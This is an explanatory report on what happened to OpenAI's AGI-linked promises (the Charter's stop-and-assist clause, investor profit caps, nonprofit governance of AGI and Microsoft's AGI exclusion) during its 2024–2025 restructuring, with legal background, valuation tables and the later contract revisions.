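# What became of OpenAI's AGI-linked promises in its 2024–2025 restructuring

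## What OpenAI promised about AGI and how its structure changed

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and in October 2025 converted that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that commits to a public purpose as well as to its stockholders. The nonprofit still controls the business. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) gave the company's value as $852 billion.

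Between 2018 and 2023, OpenAI made four promises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most paid work. It promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to building AGI first. It promised to leave AGI out of the licence it gave Microsoft, its main commercial partner. It told the U.S. Senate that its nonprofit would govern AGI. And it capped investors' returns so that the nonprofit would receive most of the profits if AGI made them very large. OpenAI made these promises in different kinds of document, some much easier to change than others, and the 2025 restructuring affected them differently.

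### The laboratory, its Charter and its investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory on 11 December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI (2024) later counted $137 million in cash donations, far less than the founders had announced. The nonprofit, legally named OpenAI, Inc., became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025 and is now usually called "the Foundation".

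Neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor the certificate of incorporation that created the nonprofit under Delaware law mentions AGI. The certificate, reproduced in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, refers only to "technology related to artificial intelligence" that will benefit the public.

The term AGI came in with OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, dates the Charter to April 2018 and found its wording unchanged since at least March 2019. The Charter gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify how to test whether a system meets this definition or who decides.

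The Charter also says that OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps someone else achieve it. Under the stop-and-assist clause, if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with the project and start assisting it. OpenAI said it was worried that the late stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions.

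Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI's research turned out to need, so in March 2019 it created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, 100 times for the first round, and the nonprofit owned everything above that. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake.

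Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In its announcement of the deal, OpenAI (2019) said that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It described AGI as a system that can master a field to the level of a world expert, and can master more fields than any one person. This doesn't match the Charter's definition, because such a system might know more than any scholar and still be unable to do most of the work that people get paid for. OpenAI therefore had two different public descriptions of AGI when the partnership began, although the partnership's terms would depend on AGI's arrival.

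By 2023 OpenAI was presenting these arrangements as parts of one safety design. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites both the stop-and-assist clause and the cap on returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2023), said that "binding legal commitments" capped profits, that each director had to serve the nonprofit's mission, and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. He added that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." According to OpenAI's website, as quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023), the nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology.

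### What makes a promise binding

A charity has no owners, and its money and property must serve the purpose stated in its founding document. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation dedicated the nonprofit's property "irrevocably" to its charitable aims and ruled out private gain. By 2025 the stated purpose had become the Charter's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter by lawyers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees who opposed the restructuring.

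A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to manage something for someone else's benefit rather than one's own. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its stockholders. Directors of a charity owe it to the charity's purpose, and through it to the public. Members of the public generally cannot sue when a charity's directors breach this duty, so state attorneys general act for them. For OpenAI, these are the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets. The Charter, published on OpenAI's website, says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". That statement did not create a legal duty by itself, and its legal weight came from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and charity law.

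A PBC has owners. It issues stock, and it can pay dividends and list on an exchange. Altman has pointed to Anthropic, xAI and the clothing company Patagonia as examples. A PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a public benefit the company has named. This duty is weaker than a charity's, because the directors may favor the stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain argued that if directors neglect the public benefit altogether, only stockholders can take them to court, and that stockholders have the least reason to do so.

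How firmly a particular promise holds depends on where the company wrote it down.

A published policy, such as a set of principles on a website, is the least binding kind of promise. The company can normally rewrite it without anyone else's consent. Still, ignoring it can embarrass the company, and it may help a court or regulator interpret the company's purpose.

A contract term is firmer, because the other party can sue. But the parties can agree to drop it without anyone else's consent, even if it was meant to benefit the public. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the AGI terms of their contract in October 2025 and again in April 2026.

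Directors cannot lawfully act against a provision in a certificate of incorporation, and changing it takes a formal vote and a new filing with the state. This is the firmest of the three forms, but OpenAI's 2015 bylaws gave the nonprofit's own directors the vote on amendments, and the purpose clause has changed since then.

An undertaking to an attorney general works much like a term in a contract with a public official. OpenAI gave several such undertakings in October 2025.

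### The four promises as they stood in 2023

A trigger, in the table below, is the event or finding that brings a promise into force.

| Promise | Trigger | Who decides | Consequence | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on investors' returns | None; in force from the day of investment | Nobody has to judge anything about AGI; each investor's agreement sets the multiple | Everything above the cap goes to the nonprofit | The nonprofit, by paying no more than the cap; behind it, the attorneys general |
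| Microsoft's exclusion from AGI | OpenAI attains AGI | The nonprofit's board | Microsoft's licences and commercial terms do not reach the new technology | OpenAI and Microsoft, as parties to the contract |
| Nonprofit governance of AGI | OpenAI attains AGI | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit chooses how, and whether, anyone uses the technology | The attorneys general, through the directors' fiduciary duty |
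| Stop-and-assist | A value-aligned, safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first; typically "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" | The Charter names no one; OpenAI would settle details case by case | OpenAI stops competing and helps the rival | The Charter names no one; at most the attorneys general, through the directors' fiduciary duty |

OpenAI designed the profit caps with AGI's profits in mind, but unlike the other promises, they applied all along, regardless of any finding about whether AGI had arrived. People tend to group them with the promises about AGI because the first investors' cap was 100 times the money invested, so it would have cost those investors nothing until OpenAI had become enormously profitable.

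The other three promises are AGI-keyed obligations, meaning duties that begin, end or change when AGI arrives or comes near. Stop-and-assist would take effect before AGI existed, based on a forecast about another organisation's project, whereas Microsoft's exclusion and the nonprofit's governance of AGI were to take effect only after a finding about OpenAI's own technology.

The nonprofit's control of the subsidiary and the limit on Microsoft's licence also depended on each other. If Microsoft had held a licence to AGI, the nonprofit could not have kept AGI off the market. Altman's sentence to the Senate therefore seems best read as describing the combined effect of these two arrangements. While both lasted, the nonprofit had choices about what to do with AGI. Not For Private Gain suggested that it could have subsidised access or even handed control to a governmental body.

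The caps and Microsoft's exclusion were contract terms, which made them firmer than stop-and-assist, a published policy. The agreements that investors and employees signed in 2019 gave the policy some support, mainly by warning signers that they could lose money if OpenAI followed the Charter. The agreements did not give the rival project or the public a right to enforce the policy.

### The restructuring, December 2024 to October 2025

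In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Five years later it was comparing itself with companies that were spending hundreds of billions on AI. It said publicly that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", the bespoke parts being the caps and the nonprofit's full control.

- 27 December 2024: OpenAI published a plan to turn the subsidiary into a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science, but it would no longer be in charge of the company.
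- April 2025: Not For Private Gain asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan. Its central argument was that no sum of money could serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as control over one of the world's leading AI companies.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI reversed course on control. OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit would go on controlling the business, a decision it had made after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The subsidiary would still become a PBC.
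- 11 September 2025: Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, referred to a non-binding outline deal with Microsoft under which the nonprofit would keep control and also own part of the PBC. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, put the value of that stake at more than $100 billion.
- 27 and 28 October 2025: OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, and Delaware's attorney general issued a conditional statement that she did not object. On the 28th OpenAI completed the change, which it calls the recapitalization.

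The December plan did not mention the caps, the nonprofit's governance of AGI or the stop-and-assist clause, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out after the deal closed. The May announcement restored the nonprofit's control but decided against it on the caps, replacing capped profits with ordinary stock for everyone. Altman wrote that capped profits had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but made less sense in "a world of many great AGI companies".

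### The structure since October 2025

The Foundation sits above OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business and has the same mission. The Foundation's special Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. It received 26% of the company as ordinary stock, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

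The two boards have mostly the same members. At the closing, every Foundation director also joined the PBC's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. That committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. Kolter attends the PBC's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, and OpenAI committed to moving a second director to the same position within a year.

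On the day the restructuring was completed, Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the "nonprofit remains in control". That is true, but its control is weaker than before. Until 2025 the nonprofit's board managed the whole enterprise. Now, Not For Private Gain found, the Foundation chooses the PBC's directors and has approval rights over safety and security decisions, while the PBC's own board handles the rest. Stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

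This weakening most directly affected the promise Altman made to the Senate. The Foundation has no separate right to govern AGI, only the powers it has over any other OpenAI model, which are its appointments and its safety committee. Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI. The campaigners called this "a poignant loss", but conceded that nonprofit governance of AGI might have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes of selling shares to the public. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing.

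## The limits on investor returns and what replaced them

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit traded its right to profits above the caps on investor returns for stock and a warrant for more stock. Whether that was a good trade depends mostly on how much money OpenAI ends up making, but also on terms that OpenAI has kept private.

### How the caps worked

OpenAI's first capped round, in 2019, limited returns to 100 times the sum invested, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. No payment was guaranteed. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI said it had told investors that it was "under no obligation" to make a profit and could put all its cash flow back into research. If OpenAI did distribute profits, the investor could collect a share until the total reached $1 billion, and any excess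 belonged to the nonprofit.

Employees' returns were also capped, as was a small stake held by the nonprofit. The nonprofit had transferred assets to the new subsidiary in 2019 and, according to OpenAI, received a capped stake equal to their market value, as estimated by an independent valuer. Not For Private Gain, relying on reports from 2023, put the nonprofit's equity at about 2%. The nonprofit's residual claim was potentially worth much more, because it covered everything left after the capped returns had been paid. OpenAI could succeed without earning enough for this claim to pay anything, but the nonprofit would receive almost everything if OpenAI became far more profitable than any company in history.

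OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to set lower multiples for later investors. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion through early 2023, and its planning documents from that time set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times its investment. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported the target, which came out on 11 May 2026 during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit to recover money from OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's cap may have been higher than its target, but a multiple of seven is consistent with OpenAI's plan to offer later investors much less than 100 times their investment.

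Some reports said that the caps would also rise every year. OpenAI has published no schedule confirming this, and Not For Private Gain noted after the restructuring that the company had not disclosed the details of the caps then in force. Annual increases would compound. At an illustrative 20% a year, a $1 billion cap would reach about $2.1 billion after four years and $6.2 billion after ten. Each year that OpenAI reinvested its cash instead of paying investors would have made the nonprofit's residual claim more remote.

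The public record also lacks the multiples for later rounds, the sum of all the caps, and the exact order of payment. If one investor reached its cap before the others, the next dollar might have gone straight to the nonprofit or to the other investors first.

### Why OpenAI set the caps and why it dropped them

OpenAI capped investor returns because it thought AGI might make more money than any group of investors should have. Greg Brockman, its president, wrote in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, it would create so much value that "all but a fraction is returned to the world", as quoted in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete. Altman once said that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that anyone could ever reach, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have."

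When Altman announced the end of the caps in May 2025, he described a different future, in which many companies would build AGI and no single one would dominate. That would make the caps likely to matter less, but it doesn't justify removing them. If many companies share the profits from AGI, each one earns less, and OpenAI's investors may never reach their limits. The caps would cost investors money only if OpenAI became enormously profitable despite the competition, and then the original worry about one group of investors would apply just as it did in 2019.

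Obsolete made a similar point and concluded that the caps were worth fighting over only if investors now saw a real chance of reaching them. That may be right, but by 2025 investors could also buy ordinary stock in competing AI companies, with no cap on their returns. In its letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI noted that Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, and that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion that year and Google as much as $75 billion. It said that many potential investors had turned down its recent funding rounds because it couldn't offer them traditional, easily understood equity. An investor might well avoid unfamiliar terms even without expecting returns to reach the cap.

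OpenAI wrote that letter to persuade a regulator, so its account of why investors stayed away deserves some caution. But OpenAI also said that the investors who did take part had made their money conditional on a change of structure, which fits the timing of SoftBank's investment. The Japanese investment group approved its remaining $22.5 billion around the time the restructuring closed, according to Obsolete.

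Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago business school professor and critic of the restructuring, has argued that a cap of 100 times the money invested "does not really constrain" OpenAI's ability to raise funds. His argument is persuasive for a cap that high, because an investor who bought in when OpenAI was worth $500 billion would not reach it until the company was worth around $50 trillion, leaving aside new share issues. But 100 was the multiple for the first round, and by 2025 OpenAI was looking for late investors. At seven times, the multiple implied by Microsoft's target, the same investor would reach the limit when the company was worth about $3.5 trillion, which some investors in AI companies consider possible.

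Competition is therefore a decent reason for OpenAI to sell simpler stock, but it doesn't justify giving the nonprofit a smaller share of very large profits if OpenAI makes them.

### What the nonprofit received

The Foundation's 26% stake was valued at about $130 billion when the deal closed, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The stake is the same ordinary stock that everyone else holds, so the Foundation benefits from any rise in OpenAI's value and no longer has to wait for investors to reach a limit on their returns.

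This was a better offer than the one OpenAI had reportedly been considering in January 2025, when the press put the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations one used. The stake later rose to $130 billion, partly because the nonprofit got a larger share. At a valuation of $500 billion, 9% to 19% would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the larger share accounts for at least $35 billion of the final figure. Obsolete, however, attributed the increase entirely to OpenAI's soaring valuation.

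The warrant, which requires a tenfold rise in the share price after 15 years, is harder to value. OpenAI says it will bring the Foundation "significant additional equity", with more shares the further the price exceeds the set level at expiry. OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares "at a set price" but gives neither the price nor the number of shares.

Those omissions matter even for a rough estimate. Ten times the closing valuation is $5 trillion. If the Foundation must pay the tenfold price for its shares, the warrant is worth nothing at exactly $5 trillion, because the Foundation would be paying full price. Yet according to Obsolete, a person involved in the talks told The Information, a technology news site, that the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI's value reached $5 trillion. Both descriptions can be accurate only if the Foundation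 pays much less than the tenfold price, perhaps almost nothing, once the share price passes the milestone.

In the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) listed the warrant among the company's governance risks because OpenAI had still not disclosed the number of shares, which left investors unable to model how much the warrant might dilute them. A stock-market listing would normally make such terms public, but OpenAI's June filing was confidential.

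The best clue so far comes from the Foundation's 2025 tax filing, which The New York Times obtained. The Foundation reported about $140.2 billion in equity at the end of that year and, separately, rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares, according to the Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights are presumably the warrant, and if so, the Foundation valued it at a little under a fifth of the value of its ordinary stock. That valuation isn't enough to work out the number of shares, because a warrant's value also depends on how volatile the stock is.

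The Foundation's current share of OpenAI is also hard to determine. The website Parameter reported on an unofficial shareholder table, circulated in April 2026, that gave the Foundation 25.8% after a $122 billion funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion. That stake would be worth about $220 billion. In June, *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* put it at roughly 25%, or more than $200 billion. By September, Not For Private Gain (2026) put it at close to $200 billion.

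The 25.8% figure for the Foundation's stake looks too high. Investors put in $122 billion, and the company was worth $852 billion afterwards, so they should own about 14% of it. If that round diluted everyone else equally, the Foundation's stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%, worth $190 billion. The higher figure could still be correct if the original 26% already allowed for some of the new shares, or if the Foundation received more stock. The table seems to be based on public filings and private share sales, so it cannot confirm either figure.

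The Foundation's stake could also shrink under OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the U.S. government 5% of their equity. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI has not said whether its 5% would come from new shares or from existing holdings such as the Foundation's.

### The exchange in numbers: an illustration

A simple model shows when each arrangement pays the nonprofit more. Let V be the total OpenAI pays out to its owners over its lifetime, and let C be the sum of all the caps. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would receive nothing until payouts passed C and everything after that, or max(0, V − C). Under the new one, it receives about 0.26V, not counting the warrant. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74, so the old structure pays the nonprofit more if lifetime payouts exceed the total of the caps by more than about 35%.

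The true value of C is unknown. The table assumes $1 trillion, purely for illustration.

| Lifetime payouts (V) | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8 trillion |

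The last row values OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, a figure Obsolete took from the assumptions of Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. Korinek has estimated that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), and the $30.9 trillion follows from his assumptions about OpenAI's share. Such numbers are hard to take literally, but the caps existed for this kind of outcome, and in this row the nonprofit's share falls from 97% to 26%.

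Most companies never become worth trillions of dollars, so the probabilities matter as much as the payoffs. Suppose that OpenAI will pay out either $0.5 trillion or $5 trillion. The nonprofit's ordinary stock then has a higher expected value than what it gave up only if the chance of the $5 trillion payout is below about 5%. If that chance is one in ten, for example, the nonprofit gave up more than it received, at least on these assumptions.

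The model leaves out several things that would change the answer, most importantly timing. The Foundation shares in every payout from the beginning and can sell stock before OpenAI has paid out anything. The residual claim would have paid only after investors had collected a great deal, and money that arrives later is worth less. Even so, at a discount rate of 7% a year, the $4 trillion in the table would have to arrive nearly 17 years after the $1.3 trillion for the two to be worth the same.

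Fundraising would also have weakened the old claim, because each new investor's cap raised C. If OpenAI had raised the $122 billion of 2026 under caps of seven times, that round alone would have added $854 billion to what OpenAI had to pay out before the nonprofit's residual claim. Perhaps the best financial argument for the exchange is that a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars would keep increasing the amount due ahead of that claim. New investment also dilutes ordinary stock, but the effect is smaller. If dilution cut the Foundation's stake from 26% to 22%, it would still receive $1.1 trillion of a $5 trillion total.

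The nonprofit's earlier stake of roughly 2% slightly favours the old structure, since it would have brought in some money even when V was below C. The warrant favours the new structure, but it would have to be huge to make up the difference. In the $5 trillion row the gap is $2.7 trillion, while The Information's source spoke of hundreds of billions. A company's market value differs from its lifetime payouts, but the comparison gives a sense of scale.

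### The argument over whether the price was fair

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz harshly criticized the exchange in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, counting the nonprofit's own share. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thought a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the stock. He valued control alone at 20% to 40% of the company's worth, before counting the profits above the caps.

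His reasoning about the residual claim is sound. If investors were paying a price that valued their capped interests at hundreds of billions of dollars, the nonprofit's claim to everything above the caps had additional value. But the price is poor evidence of what capped interests were worth, because investors expected OpenAI to remove the caps, had made their money conditional on new terms, and so were already paying in part for uncapped stock. His figure for control should also be lower, because the nonprofit still appoints the PBC's directors and so did not sell all of its control.

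The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the same charge from the public's point of view. It wrote that OpenAI "may be one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history", because it had voluntarily handed so much of the public's claim to private investors. Microsoft's gains lend this some support. Its stock in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion on the day the deal closed, well above the $92 billion it had once hoped to earn, and there is no limit on how much that stock can gain. If the old cap on Microsoft's returns was anywhere near $92 billion, the restructuring was extremely good for Microsoft.

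OpenAI argues that the nonprofit now owns a large asset it can use soon. Taylor said the Foundation had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", which the residual claim could hardly have provided. The nonprofit entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand. OpenAI also says that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also required fair terms for the nonprofit, and Delaware's attorney general had her own financial adviser.

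Even the campaigners at Not For Private Gain called the endowment a benefit of the restructuring, because it lets the nonprofit begin spending sooner. But the Foundation has spent little so far. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to the Times article. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain observed that this was less than 1% of its assets, while U.S. law requires private foundations to distribute about 5%. That rule does not apply to the Foundation, which is not legally a private foundation. Still, having money before AGI rather than afterwards is an advantage only if the Foundation uses it in time, and Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

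The approval of the advisers and the states is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the exchange could have been fair at October 2025 prices and still have moved most of the money in the extreme scenarios from the nonprofit to investors. The fair price of such a claim depends on how likely those scenarios are, and reasonable people's estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. Not For Private Gain proposed a sensible test that would compare the new stake and warrant with the expected value of the old claims, using the financial projections OpenAI gives its investors, and described a favourable result as unlikely. Nobody outside the negotiations can run the test without the terms of the caps and the warrant.

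### Does the warrant reward speed?

Not For Private Gain also worried that the warrant's target, a tenfold rise within 15 years, would give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution might be better for the public. The group feared that this incentive might bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models.

How serious this is depends on when the share price is measured. OpenAI refers to the price at expiry, which would be around October 2040. On that reading, the Foundation would gain no more from a tenfold rise in 2030 than from one in 2039, and an accident that wrecked the company before expiry would make the warrant worthless, so the Foundation has some financial reason to be careful. If it could instead claim its shares as soon as the price passed the tenfold mark, even a brief surge would be enough.

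The deadline still matters because the Foundation could miss out on the extra shares if caution delayed OpenAI's largest profits until 2045. The old residual claim gave the nonprofit an even larger interest in enormous profits, whenever they came. The test has also become more demanding in dollar terms, because it uses the share price and not the value of the company. After the dilution from the 2026 funding round, a tenfold rise from the closing price would mean a company worth nearly $6 trillion.

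Whether the warrant pays depends on the share price, so no one has to decide whether AGI exists. OpenAI and Microsoft once used a profit figure to define AGI in a similar way. A company could reach the required share price without building AGI, or miss it despite building AGI, for instance if competition kept its profits down.

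## The clause that ended Microsoft's rights at AGI

Under Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, a great deal of money depended on whether AGI existed. The original 2019 terms ended Microsoft's rights once AGI was achieved. The companies changed those terms in 2023, October 2025 and April 2026, each time reducing what Microsoft stood to lose if AGI arrived.

| Version | Trigger | Who decides | What Microsoft loses | What Microsoft keeps |
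|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI attains AGI, in nearly the Charter's sense | The nonprofit's board | Any claim to AGI technology | Its licence to pre-AGI technology |
| 2023, according to leaked documents | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | As in 2019 | As in 2019 |
| October 2025, reaffirmed February 2026 | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel verifies it | OpenAI, then the panel | Exclusivity, research rights and its share of later revenue | Models and products through 2032, including post-AGI models |
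| April 2026 | None for the licence or the revenue share; unclear for research rights | Nobody, unless the panel survives for research rights | Nothing, except perhaps research rights | A non-exclusive licence through 2032; a capped revenue share through 2030 |

### The 2019 contract

The 36-page original contract became public as an exhibit in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, about a week before closing arguments, according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Field, 2026). It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (The Verge, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). This wording is nearly identical to the Charter's, so the contract used the test of economically valuable work rather than the different description in OpenAI's announcement of the deal.

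The contract's definition differs slightly from the Charter's because it refers to "a system" rather than "systems". If OpenAI had one model that could do most legal work, another that could do most programming, and similar models for the rest of the economy, together they might have met the Charter's definition. Microsoft could still have argued that no single system met the contract's. The companies could also have disagreed about whether "most" referred to kinds of job, hours worked or wages paid.

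The Verge's item gives the definition but does not cover who declares AGI or how the companies would settle a dispute about it. According to OpenAI's website, the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had attained AGI. Musk's lawyers likewise wrote in his 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon published, that the licence left this decision to the board and covered all of OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology. As a party to the contract, Microsoft could presumably have challenged a declaration it thought was false. It is less clear whether a court would have judged for itself whether the technology was AGI or only asked whether the board had decided in good faith.

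Accounts also differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Willison writes that AGI would have made Microsoft's commercial rights "null and void", which suggests that Microsoft would have had to stop selling even the models it already offered. OpenAI described the licence as excluding AGI, which would have let Microsoft keep the earlier models. OpenAI's wording is probably more accurate, and Musk's complaint is consistent with it. The difference might not have mattered for long, because customers would have had little reason to buy the earlier models from Microsoft once OpenAI had far surpassed them.

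Microsoft had good reason to worry under either reading. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial that investing in OpenAI was a "one-way door" because Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. According to GeekWire, he said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and he wanted to make sure Microsoft had access to the intellectual property from the partnership.

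### AGI as $100 billion in profits

By 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to documents obtained by The Information and described in *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* (Maxwell, 2024).

According to The Information's report, which Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems had to be capable of earning as much as the company could ever owe its first investors, including Microsoft. The $100 billion was therefore the total of those investors' profit caps, and Microsoft's own target of $92 billion would account for most of it.

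This makes the 2023 definition look like a condition for repayment. Microsoft would not lose access to OpenAI's best technology until that technology could earn enough to cover everything OpenAI might ever owe Microsoft. This was a sensible request for an investor, and it gave the companies a number to argue about instead of only the description in the 2019 wording.

The leaked definition was worse for the nonprofit than the Charter's. A system that could do most paid work would be AGI under the Charter, but if several rivals sold equally good systems at close to cost, OpenAI might never make $100 billion from it. Microsoft's licence would then still cover the system. If the leaked definition was the only one in force, the contract reserved much less for the nonprofit than Altman's Senate testimony that year suggested.

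The $100 billion profit test may not have been the only definition of AGI in force. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, wrote that before October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration based on a high-performing model. That fear is hard to understand if OpenAI had to show that it could earn $100 billion. Perhaps the 2019 definition still applied alongside the profit test, or perhaps Microsoft thought the words "ability to generate" left too much room, since they would let OpenAI rely on an optimistic forecast.

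Musk had the opposite complaint. His lawyers pointed out in 2024 that the board had never determined that AGI had been reached, "thus giving Microsoft unfettered access" to OpenAI's technology. Both worries were reasonable, because OpenAI had reason to delay a declaration while it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and to speed it up when it wanted to work with other cloud companies.

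### The expert panel

OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to complete the recapitalization, and the companies rewrote the clause as part of that deal. Under the new terms, OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*).

Even a verified declaration would leave Microsoft with its most valuable rights. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not explain what the guardrails were or who would set them. Several other terms would change at AGI:

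- Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive.
- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would lose its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.
- The agreement that gave Microsoft a share of OpenAI's revenue would end, although OpenAI might still have earlier amounts to pay, since the companies had spread the payments over a longer period.
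- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.
- Microsoft could build AGI with OpenAI's technology without observing "compute thresholds", which until then applied to any such models. OpenAI described the thresholds as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

These terms gave OpenAI a strong financial reason to declare AGI early. It paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI took in $50 billion in a year, having the panel verify AGI at the start of that year would have saved it $10 billion. Nolan called the panel a win for Microsoft. It meant OpenAI could no longer end the payments by declaring AGI itself.

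But the panel could only stop a false declaration. It had no announced power to open an inquiry if OpenAI built AGI and didn't declare it, and neither Microsoft nor the Foundation gained a right to request one. This was a serious gap for anyone who wanted to know whether AGI had arrived, though not a problem for Microsoft, which would keep its exclusive rights and revenue share as long as OpenAI declared nothing.

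The companies also left it unclear, as TechRadar noted, who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members and how they would reach a decision. OpenAI's announcement added a procedure but gave no definition of AGI for the experts to apply, so TechRadar seems too generous in saying that the deal helped turn AGI from a buzzword into a formal technical milestone. The choice of members also depends on the definition, because a panel told to look for $100 billion in potential profits would need different experts from one told to compare AI with human workers.

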